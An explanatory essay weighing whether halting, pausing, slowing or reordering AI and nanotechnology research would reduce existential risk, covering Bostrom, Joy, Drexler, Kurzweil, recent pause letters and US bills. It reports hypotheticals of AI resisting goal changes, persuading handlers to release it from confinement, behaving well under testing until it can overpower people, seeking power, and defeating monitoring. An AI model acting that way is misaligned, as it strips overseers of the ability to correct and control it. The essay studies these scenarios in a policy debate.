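# Would slowing or halting AI and nanotechnology research lower existential risk?

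## The two technologies and the call to give them up

Some scientists and philosophers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. Some think the same of molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building products to atomic precision. Some of them have concluded that researchers should stop working on these technologies, or at least slow down. The prominent computer scientist Bill Joy gave a widely read early version of this view in his essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Critics often call this view the Luddite argument. Whether a halt would make humanity safer depends largely on whether anyone could stop every researcher, and on how well humanity would fare without the technologies.

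### Existential risk and extinction risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

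Extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out, is narrower than existential risk. Of Bostrom's four kinds of existential disaster, only the "bang" is by definition a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people live on, but civilization never develops much further. In a "shriek", civilization develops but achieves only a small part of what was possible, for instance because a small group controls the first superintelligent machine and imposes its values on everyone else. A "whimper" is a slow and irrevocable loss of the things people value. The difference matters for proposals to halt research because permanent stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

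Nobody can estimate the size of these risks from past accidents. Bostrom therefore uses "risk" in a subjective sense, relative to what people know at the time. For example, some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it had some reason for doubt. Estimates of the danger from AI and nanotechnology are also judgments based on incomplete knowledge, which later knowledge may overturn.

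### Superintelligence

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far superior to the ablest human minds in almost every field, including original scientific work, sound judgment and dealing with other people. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good at only one game. Corporations and the scientific community don't qualify either. They achieve things that no single person could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do worse than an individual at many tasks.

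The fear is that such a machine could kill everyone without malice. Its designers would set its goals, on purpose or by mistake, and great intelligence does not guarantee humane goals. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that aim, because a machine with a different aim would make fewer paperclips. It would also plan better than its makers and could invent technologies they lacked, so they might be unable to stop it. Locking it in a computer with only a text link to the outside might fail, since it could persuade its handlers to let it out. It would then turn the Earth, and later growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, killing people because they were in the way.

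This argument depends mainly on two assumptions, that the designers get the goals wrong and that superior intellect brings enough power to overcome all resistance. Bostrom openly states the second as an assumption. The reasoning about goals also offers some hope, because a machine that truly aimed at human welfare would have the same motive to keep that aim. This is why Bostrom puts so much stress on the goals it starts with.

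As of December 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) do much of the work at the leading AI laboratories. No system yet meets Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in practically every field.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought molecular nanotechnology to public attention in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). The idea is to hold reactive molecules in a chosen position and orientation so that they bond only where the designer wants. Living cells already do something similar with enzymes and ribosomes. An assembler is a device that guides such reactions. Bostrom describes a "fairly general" one as able to build a large range of three-dimensional structures to atomic precision, given a detailed design, some feedstock chemicals and a supply of energy. Drexler told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that his concept does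 not include a "universal assembler", the box that can make anything often imagined in popular accounts. Chemists have long disputed whether even a general assembler is feasible.

A replicator is a machine that makes copies of itself from materials around it. An assembler need not be a replicator. Ventura (2026) points out in *Engines of Creation at 40* that a factory does not have to reproduce itself, just as a semiconductor plant does not have to make other semiconductor plants.

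Much of the alarm comes from how fast replicators could multiply. *Engines of Creation* gives an example, reproduced in the technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, of a replicator that consists of a billion atoms and can place a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in a thousand seconds, about as fast as a bacterium does in good conditions. Because each copy would also make copies, the population would double every thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 2³⁶ replicators, about 69 billion. Replicators in a bottle of chemicals would stop multiplying when the chemicals ran out, but ones that could feed on plants, soil or other organic matter could continue for much longer.

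Drexler warned in 1986 that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" of this kind could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The scenario became known as "gray goo" or, more soberly, global ecophagy, the eating of the environment. He later came to think it had distorted the whole debate. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented as a scientific answer to an overactive fear. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) wrote that tiny self-replicating machines would be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that desktop-sized factories could do the same work better. Runaway replicators remained possible under the laws of physics, as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported, but an engineer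 who wanted to make useful goods would have no reason to build one.

Bostrom ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways intelligent life could suddenly die out, ahead of nuclear war. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental gray goo sixth, though he offered the order only as a starting point for discussion. He thought careful engineering could prevent accidents. Designers could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or keep them in sealed containers. These precautions would not stop an attacker who built a destructive replicator on purpose. Bostrom thought such a replicator would be considerably easier to design than a worldwide defense against it, and that building one would require neither rare isotopes nor a large, conspicuous plant.

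Two evenly matched states with advanced nanotechnology might also have strong reasons to build up arms quickly and, in a crisis, to strike first. Military use would make the risks of attack and accident harder to separate, because an army may accept dangers in its weapons that no manufacturer would accept in a product.

No general assembler exists in December 2026. The nearest thing to one is a set of experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report placing nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X on a silicon surface, at four degrees above absolute zero. They also built two four-atom carbon chains side by side, in four steps that each succeeded between 84 and 97 percent of the time. Together, those rates give about a 70 percent chance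 that all four steps succeed, and a useful machine would take far more steps. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for readers who hope that nanotechnology will one day revive frozen patients, welcomes the results but says they do not amount to a molecular assembler. AI has begun to help with this kind of work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that manipulates individual molecules.

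### Joy's call for relinquishment

Joy was an unlikely person to call for less technology. He was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company, and had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. His unease began in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about a future in which people merge with machines. It included a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. The passage described how society might drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but was uncomfortable to find some merit in the reasoning.

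The essay groups genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (in which Joy included intelligent machines) because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or a nanoscale or full-sized robot could multiply and get out of control. Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network, and he feared what the same process would do in the physical world.

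Joy was just as troubled by how little an attacker would need. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, scarce raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs had usually been large. Joy thought that know-how alone would be enough with the newer technologies, and that small groups or even individuals could acquire it. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the older weapons mostly in their own laboratories, whereas companies were now pursuing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit. Each step would look small and sensible, and market competition would discourage anyone from pausing.

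Joy considered other options before he settled on relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of a technology. Emigration into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might well follow the emigrants. Defensive shields, which Drexler had proposed in 1986 among other strategies, seemed to Joy about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. A nanotechnological immune system for the planet might attack the biosphere, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. Joy therefore wanted people to hold back the most dangerous technologies by giving up the search for "certain kinds of knowledge".

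Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of ethical conduct, modeled on the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle on violations even at high personal cost. He cited the physicist Hans Bethe, a veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. Joy extended that duty to knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He added that if he came to believe his own software was making the world more dangerous, he would be morally obliged to stop writing it. Governments would have to verify compliance in company laboratories and in cyberspace on an unprecedented scale, and Joy admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets.

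Bill Joy never said exactly which research should end. He wanted to relinquish "certain" technologies within the three fields, and humanity would first have to agree on what it wanted. He thought a breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but more than twenty-six have passed without one. His date for an intelligent robot, 2030, is still ahead, and AI has come far closer to what he feared than nanotechnology has. His emphasis on self-replication also fits germs and nanoscale machines better than it fits AI. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, would be dangerous even as a single copy because it can outwit everyone.

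### The word "Luddite"

The original Luddites were English textile workers. In 1811 knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking into workshops and smashing the knitting frames of employers who used them to turn out cheap goods and force down pay. They issued threats in the name of Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice, and the movement soon spread to cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged more than a dozen men at York. Many Luddites were skilled at working with machines, and they objected to the use of machinery to destroy their livelihoods. The word later came to mean anyone who dislikes new technology.

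The label "Luddite" has been part of the argument about AI from early on. Kurzweil's book places the Kaczynski passage under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". Joy agreed that Kaczynski was a Luddite but wrote that saying so did not dismiss his argument. Joy insisted that he was not a Luddite himself, and he credited the Industrial Revolution with immeasurable improvements in everyone's life. In 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to a loose group of scientists and public figures who had warned that AI could spell doom for humanity. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither Elon Musk nor Stephen Hawking was personally a Luddite, and then defended AI as a source of productivity, jobs and higher wages.

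That would have been a relevant reply to a Nottinghamshire knitter, but it does not address the claim that AI might kill everyone, because people who make that claim can accept all of it. The label "Luddite" suggests that opponents of machinery are probably wrong again, but a country that brought in new looms could watch what happened and then pay relief to those who lost their work, or change the law. Bostrom lists the futility of trial and error among the distinguishing features of existential risks, because nobody would be in a position to learn from a mistake of that size. Joy's fears may still be exaggerated, but the fate of the knitters is poor evidence either way. It is more relevant to whether a halt is practical, since the Luddites broke many frames and the machines spread anyway.

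## Halting, pausing, slowing and reordering research

People who fear AI and nanotechnology have proposed measures ranging from a permanent end to some kinds of research to a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Critics often respond to all of these proposals in the same way, but a strong objection to a permanent ban may be a weak one to a short delay. Four proposals are especially easy to confuse: halting, pausing, slowing and reordering research.

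| Proposal | What it restricts | For how long | How it could lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent relinquishment | A whole field, or particular devices and experiments within it | Forever | Nobody ever builds the dangerous thing |
| Moratorium | The same kinds of work | Until a set date, or until stated conditions hold | Safety work catches up while the dangerous work stands still |
| General slowdown | The pace of a whole field, without stopping any part of it | As long as the brake stays on | Each new capability arrives later, which leaves more time to test it and respond |
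| Differential technological development | Dangerous technologies, while protective ones get extra support | Until the protection is in place | Defenses arrive before the thing they defend against |

A permanent ban has to hold against every would-be developer in every later generation. Even a small yearly chance that someone develops the technology despite the ban adds up over centuries to near-certain failure. A moratorium has to hold only until a set date or until a set condition is met, but it lowers the risk only if people use the time to prepare, because otherwise they face the same danger a few years later.

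A general slowdown can make things worse if it delays protective work as much as dangerous work. Suppose a destructive replicator is ten years away and a working defense against it is fifteen years away, leaving the world exposed for five years. If governments halve the speed of all nanotechnology research, the replicator arrives in year twenty and the defense in year thirty, so the exposure doubles to ten years. If they halve the speed of work on the replicator alone, the defense is ready five years before the replicator. In general, when the danger would arrive before the defense, slowing both by the same factor multiplies the period of exposure by that factor, while slowing only the dangerous work shortens or eliminates it. Supporters of slower AI development usually expect laws, institutions and safety research to continue at their ordinary speed, so they are already proposing a partly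 differential slowdown.

### Drexler's case against a halt

In chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*, published fourteen years before Joy's essay, Drexler considered four ways to stop both AI and nanotechnology and rejected them all.

He discussed personal restraint least. Individuals can decline to do dangerous research, but others would continue it.

Campaigners could instead lobby for laws against the research in their own city, country or alliance. Drexler thought such a movement could win only where the people hold power, so its greatest possible success would give the lead to a more repressive state. He saw some sense in giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because bombs cannot occupy territory or rule people, and a disarmed nation could still resist an occupier. He did not think resistance would work against a state with advanced AI or nanotechnology, because such a state could rule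 or exterminate even "a nation of Gandhis". Failed campaigns would also do harm, by using up activists' energy and turning worried researchers into opponents.

Drexler found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising, but still almost impossible to negotiate and enforce. A nuclear ban is easier to define because nuclear technology needs certain isotopes of rare metals. Biochemistry leads by small steps to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing leads the same way to AI. Each step brings medical, military and economic benefits, so governments would struggle to agree on where to stop. Violations would also be hard to detect. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, so inspectors can at least limit the size of a secret nuclear force, but dangerous replicators would be microscopic and AI software is intangible.

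The remaining option was to suppress research by force. Drexler thought secret work would be so hard to find that one power would have to conquer and occupy its rivals, some of them armed with nuclear weapons. The conqueror would then have to suppress its own research, despite being a major technological power with a proven willingness to use its army, and monitor the whole world indefinitely. If it ever failed, a threat would emerge in secret, and the ban would have prevented open work on defenses.

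Drexler wrote during the Cold War and had the Soviet Union in mind as the rival, but the worry about rivals persists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, since he heads Anthropic, one of the companies that a halt to AI development would stop. But Drexler reached the same conclusion decades before any such company existed.

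The lack of a natural stopping point seems a weaker objection to halting research than Drexler supposed, because governments already enforce arbitrary limits, such as speed limits on roads. His point about benefits is harder to answer, because anyone about to reach an arbitrary limit will always have good medical or military reasons to move it.

Drexler accepted what he called "selective, intelligently targeted delay", which would postpone threats until people were ready for them. The democracies would keep their technological lead but use part of it to proceed more cautiously. They could destroy the records of how they made the first crude assemblers, to make the work harder for others to repeat. They could also confine experiments to sealed assembler laboratories, which Drexler imagined as devices the size of a thumb with a working space no wider than a human hair. Information could leave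 the device, but any attempt to open it would set off a charge that destroyed the contents. Engineers could safely build replicators inside and use them to test experimental defenses. Drexler called such measures delaying tactics and wanted to use the time to build "active shields", automated defenses that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack germs.

Drexler's delay asks the leaders to hold back only their own work, and only while their lead lasts. It therefore needs neither an enforceable halt nor agreement from rivals, but it gives little protection when the lead is short. Drexler saw this weakness and warned that leaders who feared losing the race could panic. His plan also assumes that active shields would work, and Joy thought they might be as dangerous as the replicators.

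### Broad and fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil, whose book had first alarmed Joy, answered him in October 2000 in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000). He agreed that self-replicating technologies were feasible and dangerous, and said he often defended Joy on this point against skeptics. But he disagreed with Joy about how much research to give up.

Broad relinquishment means abandoning a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil thought this untenable because nanotechnology is where a long trend toward smaller machines leads. Countless projects with different goals are advancing that trend, so there is no central program to close. Giving up all of biotechnology would mean canceling treatments for millions of people with cancer. He also expected a broad ban to push the work underground, where only the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have the expertise.

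Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up particular dangerous designs while the rest of the field carries on. Kurzweil's main example was a proposed Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop physical devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also suggested a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. In what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle calls the "broadcast architecture", each machine has to get those instructions from a secure central server, so an escaped machine could not multiply on its own.

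Rules like these would mainly help prevent accidents. A terrorist could ignore them and build a replicator that carries its own instructions, which is why Kurzweil also wanted regulators, computer-assisted police surveillance and technological "immune" responses. He took some comfort from computer viruses, estimating their damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. But defenders improved antivirus software by learning from repeated attacks, and a lethal replicator might not give them a second chance. Kurzweil expected people to respond far more intensely to a threat that could kill them, which is plausible, but they would still have to respond in time.

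Kurzweil may also have made Joy's proposal sound broader than it was, since Joy had asked for limits on "certain" kinds of knowledge without naming them. Still, the distinction between broad and narrow restrictions is useful because a restriction's scope doesn't determine how long it lasts. A narrow ban, such as one on replicators that can live in the wild, could be permanent, while a halt to all AI research could last six months.

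### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom also thought the world probably could not prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while power was divided among many states, surveillance was limited, and the technology needed neither rare materials nor large factories. A ban that is sometimes broken can be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little illegal production does limited harm, but a single release of replicators that can survive in the wild could kill everyone.

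Governments and funders have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and so over which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. In nanotechnology, this would mean deploying defenses before many independent powers could mount an attack. In biotechnology, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

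This plan can work even if some laboratories evade it. In the earlier example, governments slow the replicator to year twenty, and the defense is ready in year fifteen. If a secret laboratory finished its replicator in year sixteen, the defense would already be in place. A permanent ban that had also stopped work on defenses would have left no defense against that replicator.

It is hard to tell in advance which research is protective. Bostrom considered research that helps attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security, but he welcomed it in countries he considered responsible because it would increase their lead. AI is especially hard to classify. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defenses against careless or malicious ones. Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because he thought it could help with many other dangers,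 but many people who fear it would make it the first technology to delay.

Bostrom supported a temporary moratorium as well as reordering. He imagined that a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, that designs for destructive replicators are already on the Internet, and that other laboratories will soon catch up. He thought governments would then have to restrict and closely monitor the use of assemblers until someone had deployed reliable countermeasures. As a last resort, he was willing to use military force against countries that refused to join.

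### Proposals for AI since 2023

In March 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the request did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories wanted a "verifiable" pause but did not explain how to verify it, and that they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The companies did not pause, and they have since released far more powerful models.

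The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), had a more distant target and no end date. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until there was broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. These two conditions make the prohibition a moratorium, though the wording does not promise that it would end once both were met. The moratorium is also fine-grained in Kurzweil's sense, because the signatories welcome AI tools that fall short of superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the early supporters.

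By 2026 much of the debate had moved from stopping to slowing. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the signatories wanted the means to slow development later and did not call for slowing it now. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, reach AI above a specified level of capability. Amodei rejects a pause but favors slowing down, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build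 their own successors.

Three proposals before the US Congress would give the government some control over frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. None was law in early December 2026. The proposals differ a good deal, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

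The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July 2026, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would formalize what the government has already been doing case by case. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of one of its models.

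Neither bill fits neatly into any of the four categories. A company that was denied a license under the MONITOR Act could not release its model, but it might continue training a stronger one. Such a rule could slow research indirectly by making it less profitable, and it could protect the public from misuse of released models. It would offer less protection against a model that escaped its developers' control before release.

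The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a general slowdown. It is sponsored by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues describe a provision under which CAISI, the government's center for testing AI, could require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research while allowing research led by people to continue. How much the act slowed AI development would depend on the limits CAISI chose.

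The draft would also allow short-notice halts. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

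SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would slow frontier AI research by law. It would apply to developers that have spent more than a billion dollars on this research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. From April 2027, these companies could devote only a set percentage of their computing power to frontier research. They would also have to wait for a set period after finishing a new model before using it to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, explain these rules in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). The limit on computing power is a general slowdown. The waiting period is closer to differential technological development, because a company could still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

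### A moratorium "until proven safe"

Suppose a government stops all work on superintelligence until someone proves it safe, but nobody can say what would count as proof. Since nobody could ever show that this condition had been met, the ban would last until lawmakers repealed it for some other reason. Although formally a temporary moratorium, it would work as a permanent relinquishment, and its supporters should have to defend it as one.

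Bostrom's condition for assemblers is easier to apply. Engineers could in principle test a defense against replicators in something like Drexler's sealed laboratories, although someone would still have to decide when it was reliable enough. Superintelligence is harder to test because a machine with bad goals might behave well while people could still switch it off. Good behavior in testing would be weak evidence of what it would do once it could overpower them. Strict proof is probably too much to ask in any case. Even Amodei, who believes safe AI is possible, says the risks can never fall to exactly zero. A workable condition would therefore have to state how much risk is acceptable and who estimates it.

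The 2025 statement's condition is scientific consensus, not proof. Pollsters could measure that once people agreed on which scientists to ask and how large a majority counts as "broad", though the scientists might still be wrong. Besides a six-month pause, the 2023 letter had a vaguer condition. Its signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only "once we are confident" that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, but they didn't specify whose confidence matters.

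Without an agreed test of safety, whether work continues depends on who has to prove their case. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so under his approach work continues until someone makes the case against it. The moratorium puts the burden of proof on those who want to resume work. The lack of a test doesn't refute the moratorium, because its supporters can reply that nobody should build a machine if nobody knows how to check whether it will kill everyone.

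Lawmakers could turn such a ban into a real moratorium by adding an expiry date, so that it would lapse unless they voted to renew it. They would also have to allow research into what would count as good evidence of safety. A halt to all AI research would prevent much of that work, just as Drexler feared that suppression by force would prevent work on active shields. A ban limited to superintelligence would allow experiments on weaker systems, but some of those experiments would also teach people how to build a superintelligence. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide how close researchers could come to building one.

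## The argument premise by premise

A complete ban on advanced AI and molecular nanotechnology is the most ambitious of these proposals, and the case for it is the easiest to lay out. In its strongest version, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The technologies carry a substantial risk of human extinction.
2. A ban would stop everyone who might develop them, or at least enough people to prevent a disaster.
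3. Humanity's prospects without the technologies are good.
4. The ban would not create a comparable danger of its own.
5. Therefore, a ban would lower existential risk.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If the technologies carry no serious risk, a ban prevents nothing, and humanity loses any chance to use them against other dangers. If the danger is real but the ban doesn't stop every developer, those who continue might still cause the disaster.

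Premise 3 is easy to overlook because a technology can be very dangerous and still be safer than going without it. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) asks what to do about an AI with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if humanity would otherwise have a 60 percent chance of dying out from something else. Banning that AI would raise the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Premise 4 matters because enforcing a ban can also be dangerous. If a ban would work only after one country conquered its nuclear-armed rivals, as Drexler feared, the war might be as dangerous as the banned technology.

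Refuting a premise doesn't prove that a ban would make things worse, because a ban that some people evade might still delay a disaster long enough to matter. The premises are also matters of degree, so numerical estimates help.

### When a ban breaks even

Let G be the risk of existential catastrophe without a ban. A ban may hold, in which case the risk is h. It may also leak, meaning that someone it failed to stop develops the technology, in which case the risk is L. If q is the chance that the ban holds, the overall risk under a ban is

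qh + (1 − q)L

A ban lowers risk when this figure is less than G. If L is greater than both G and h, rearranging the inequality gives

q > (L − G)/(L − h)

In effect, premise 1 is that G is high and premise 2 is that q is high. Premises 3 and 4 concern h, which includes any danger that enforcement creates and the background risk from everything other than the two technologies.

If G = 0.216, L = 0.412 and h = 0.10, the formula gives 0.196/0.312, so q must exceed about 0.63. A ban that holds lowers the risk by 11.6 percentage points and one that leaks raises it by 19.6, so the ban has to be about 1.7 times as likely to hold as to leak. With even odds, a ban would raise the risk from 21.6 to 25.6 percent. With an 80 percent chance of holding, it would lower the risk to about 16 percent.

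If the world without the technologies is more dangerous, with h at 0.20, a ban that holds lowers the risk by only 1.6 percentage points, while a leak still raises it by as much as before. For the ban to lower the risk overall, q must then exceed about 0.92. With the same 80 percent chance of holding, the ban now raises the risk to about 24 percent.

| Risk without a ban (G) | Risk if the ban leaks (L) | Risk if it holds (h) | Chance of holding needed (q) |
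|---|---|---|---|
| 0.216 | 0.412 | 0.10 | More than about 0.63 |
| 0.216 | 0.412 | 0.20 | More than about 0.92 |
| 0.216 | 0.300 | 0.10 | More than 0.42 |
| 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.10 | Any chance above zero |
| 0.216 | 0.412 | 0.25 | No chance is high enough |

If a leak is no worse than having no ban and h is below G, a ban with any chance of success helps. Much therefore depends on whether people who evade a ban would be more dangerous than open developers. If a leak is worse than having no ban and h exceeds G, no such ban helps, because even perfect enforcement leaves humanity in more danger than before.

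These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and the decimal places only make the arithmetic easy to check. The four quantities must also cover the same period, so for a moratorium, h must include the risk humanity runs when work resumes.

The break-even point may stay the same even if the technologies are less dangerous. With G at 0.1116, L at 0.1312 and h still at 0.10, q must again exceed about 0.63. But even a perfect ban would then lower the risk by little more than one percentage point, and its supporters would have to weigh that against everything people would give up. How much a ban could achieve therefore depends heavily on whether premise 1 is true.

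### The case for premise 1

The case that nanotechnology is dangerous still rests on engineering arguments like Bostrom's. Most of the current dispute is about AI.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes two routes by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to disaster even if it isn't hostile. AGI means AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of fields, including new ones. In the gradual route, people hand over more and more decisions because machines do the work better or more cheaply, until replacing the machines becomes very hard. In the sudden route, AGIs quickly become far more numerous or intelligent, for example by improving their own software.

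The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed a more detailed argument, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out in six steps. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and people will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with bad goals that still look attractive to use. Some of the agents with bad goals will seek power over people. Eventually humanity will lose all control, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The last step doesn't require extinction, since people might survive under AI control, so Carlsmith's conclusion is somewhat broader than premise 1.

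### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because organizations adapt slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that calling AI "normal" does not mean adapting to it will be trivial.

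Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against the intentions of its developers or users, is by far the most speculative danger. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put nuclear war in a different class because no observation made today could reveal whether one will happen.

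Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give a paperclip maximizer enough power to do harm. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception, and cybersecurity and financial controls limit what a bad system can do.

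The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within about a decade, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group rejects the special category of speculative risk. Skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of death from nuclear war, so that risk has no solid, objective probability either. The group also cites early March 2020, when some commentators dismissed the danger of a COVID-19 pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. In its view, Narayanan and Kapoor treat deep uncertainty as evidence of safety.

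That criticism is partly unfair. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI risks, build early warning systems and protect whistleblowers, all of which would help if the danger is real. They object to restrictions that would do harm if it is not. Limiting advanced AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and expose many products to the same flaw in a single model. But their argument is mainly about premises 2 and 4, and it doesn't settle how large the danger is.

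The two sides disagree more fundamentally about how capable AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at human level, since new methods have repeatedly improved on the best human forecasters of the day. It accepts that monitoring and other outside controls can work on systems of roughly human ability, but compares a hostile superintelligence to a foreign spy agency, against which a good password is little use. The CIA still worries about its own employees' loyalty despite having excellent cybersecurity.

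Narayanan and Kapoor's case also has gaps. They leave out military AI. Their account of slow, careful adoption fits hospitals better than AI laboratories, which face little regulation and start using their own models quickly.

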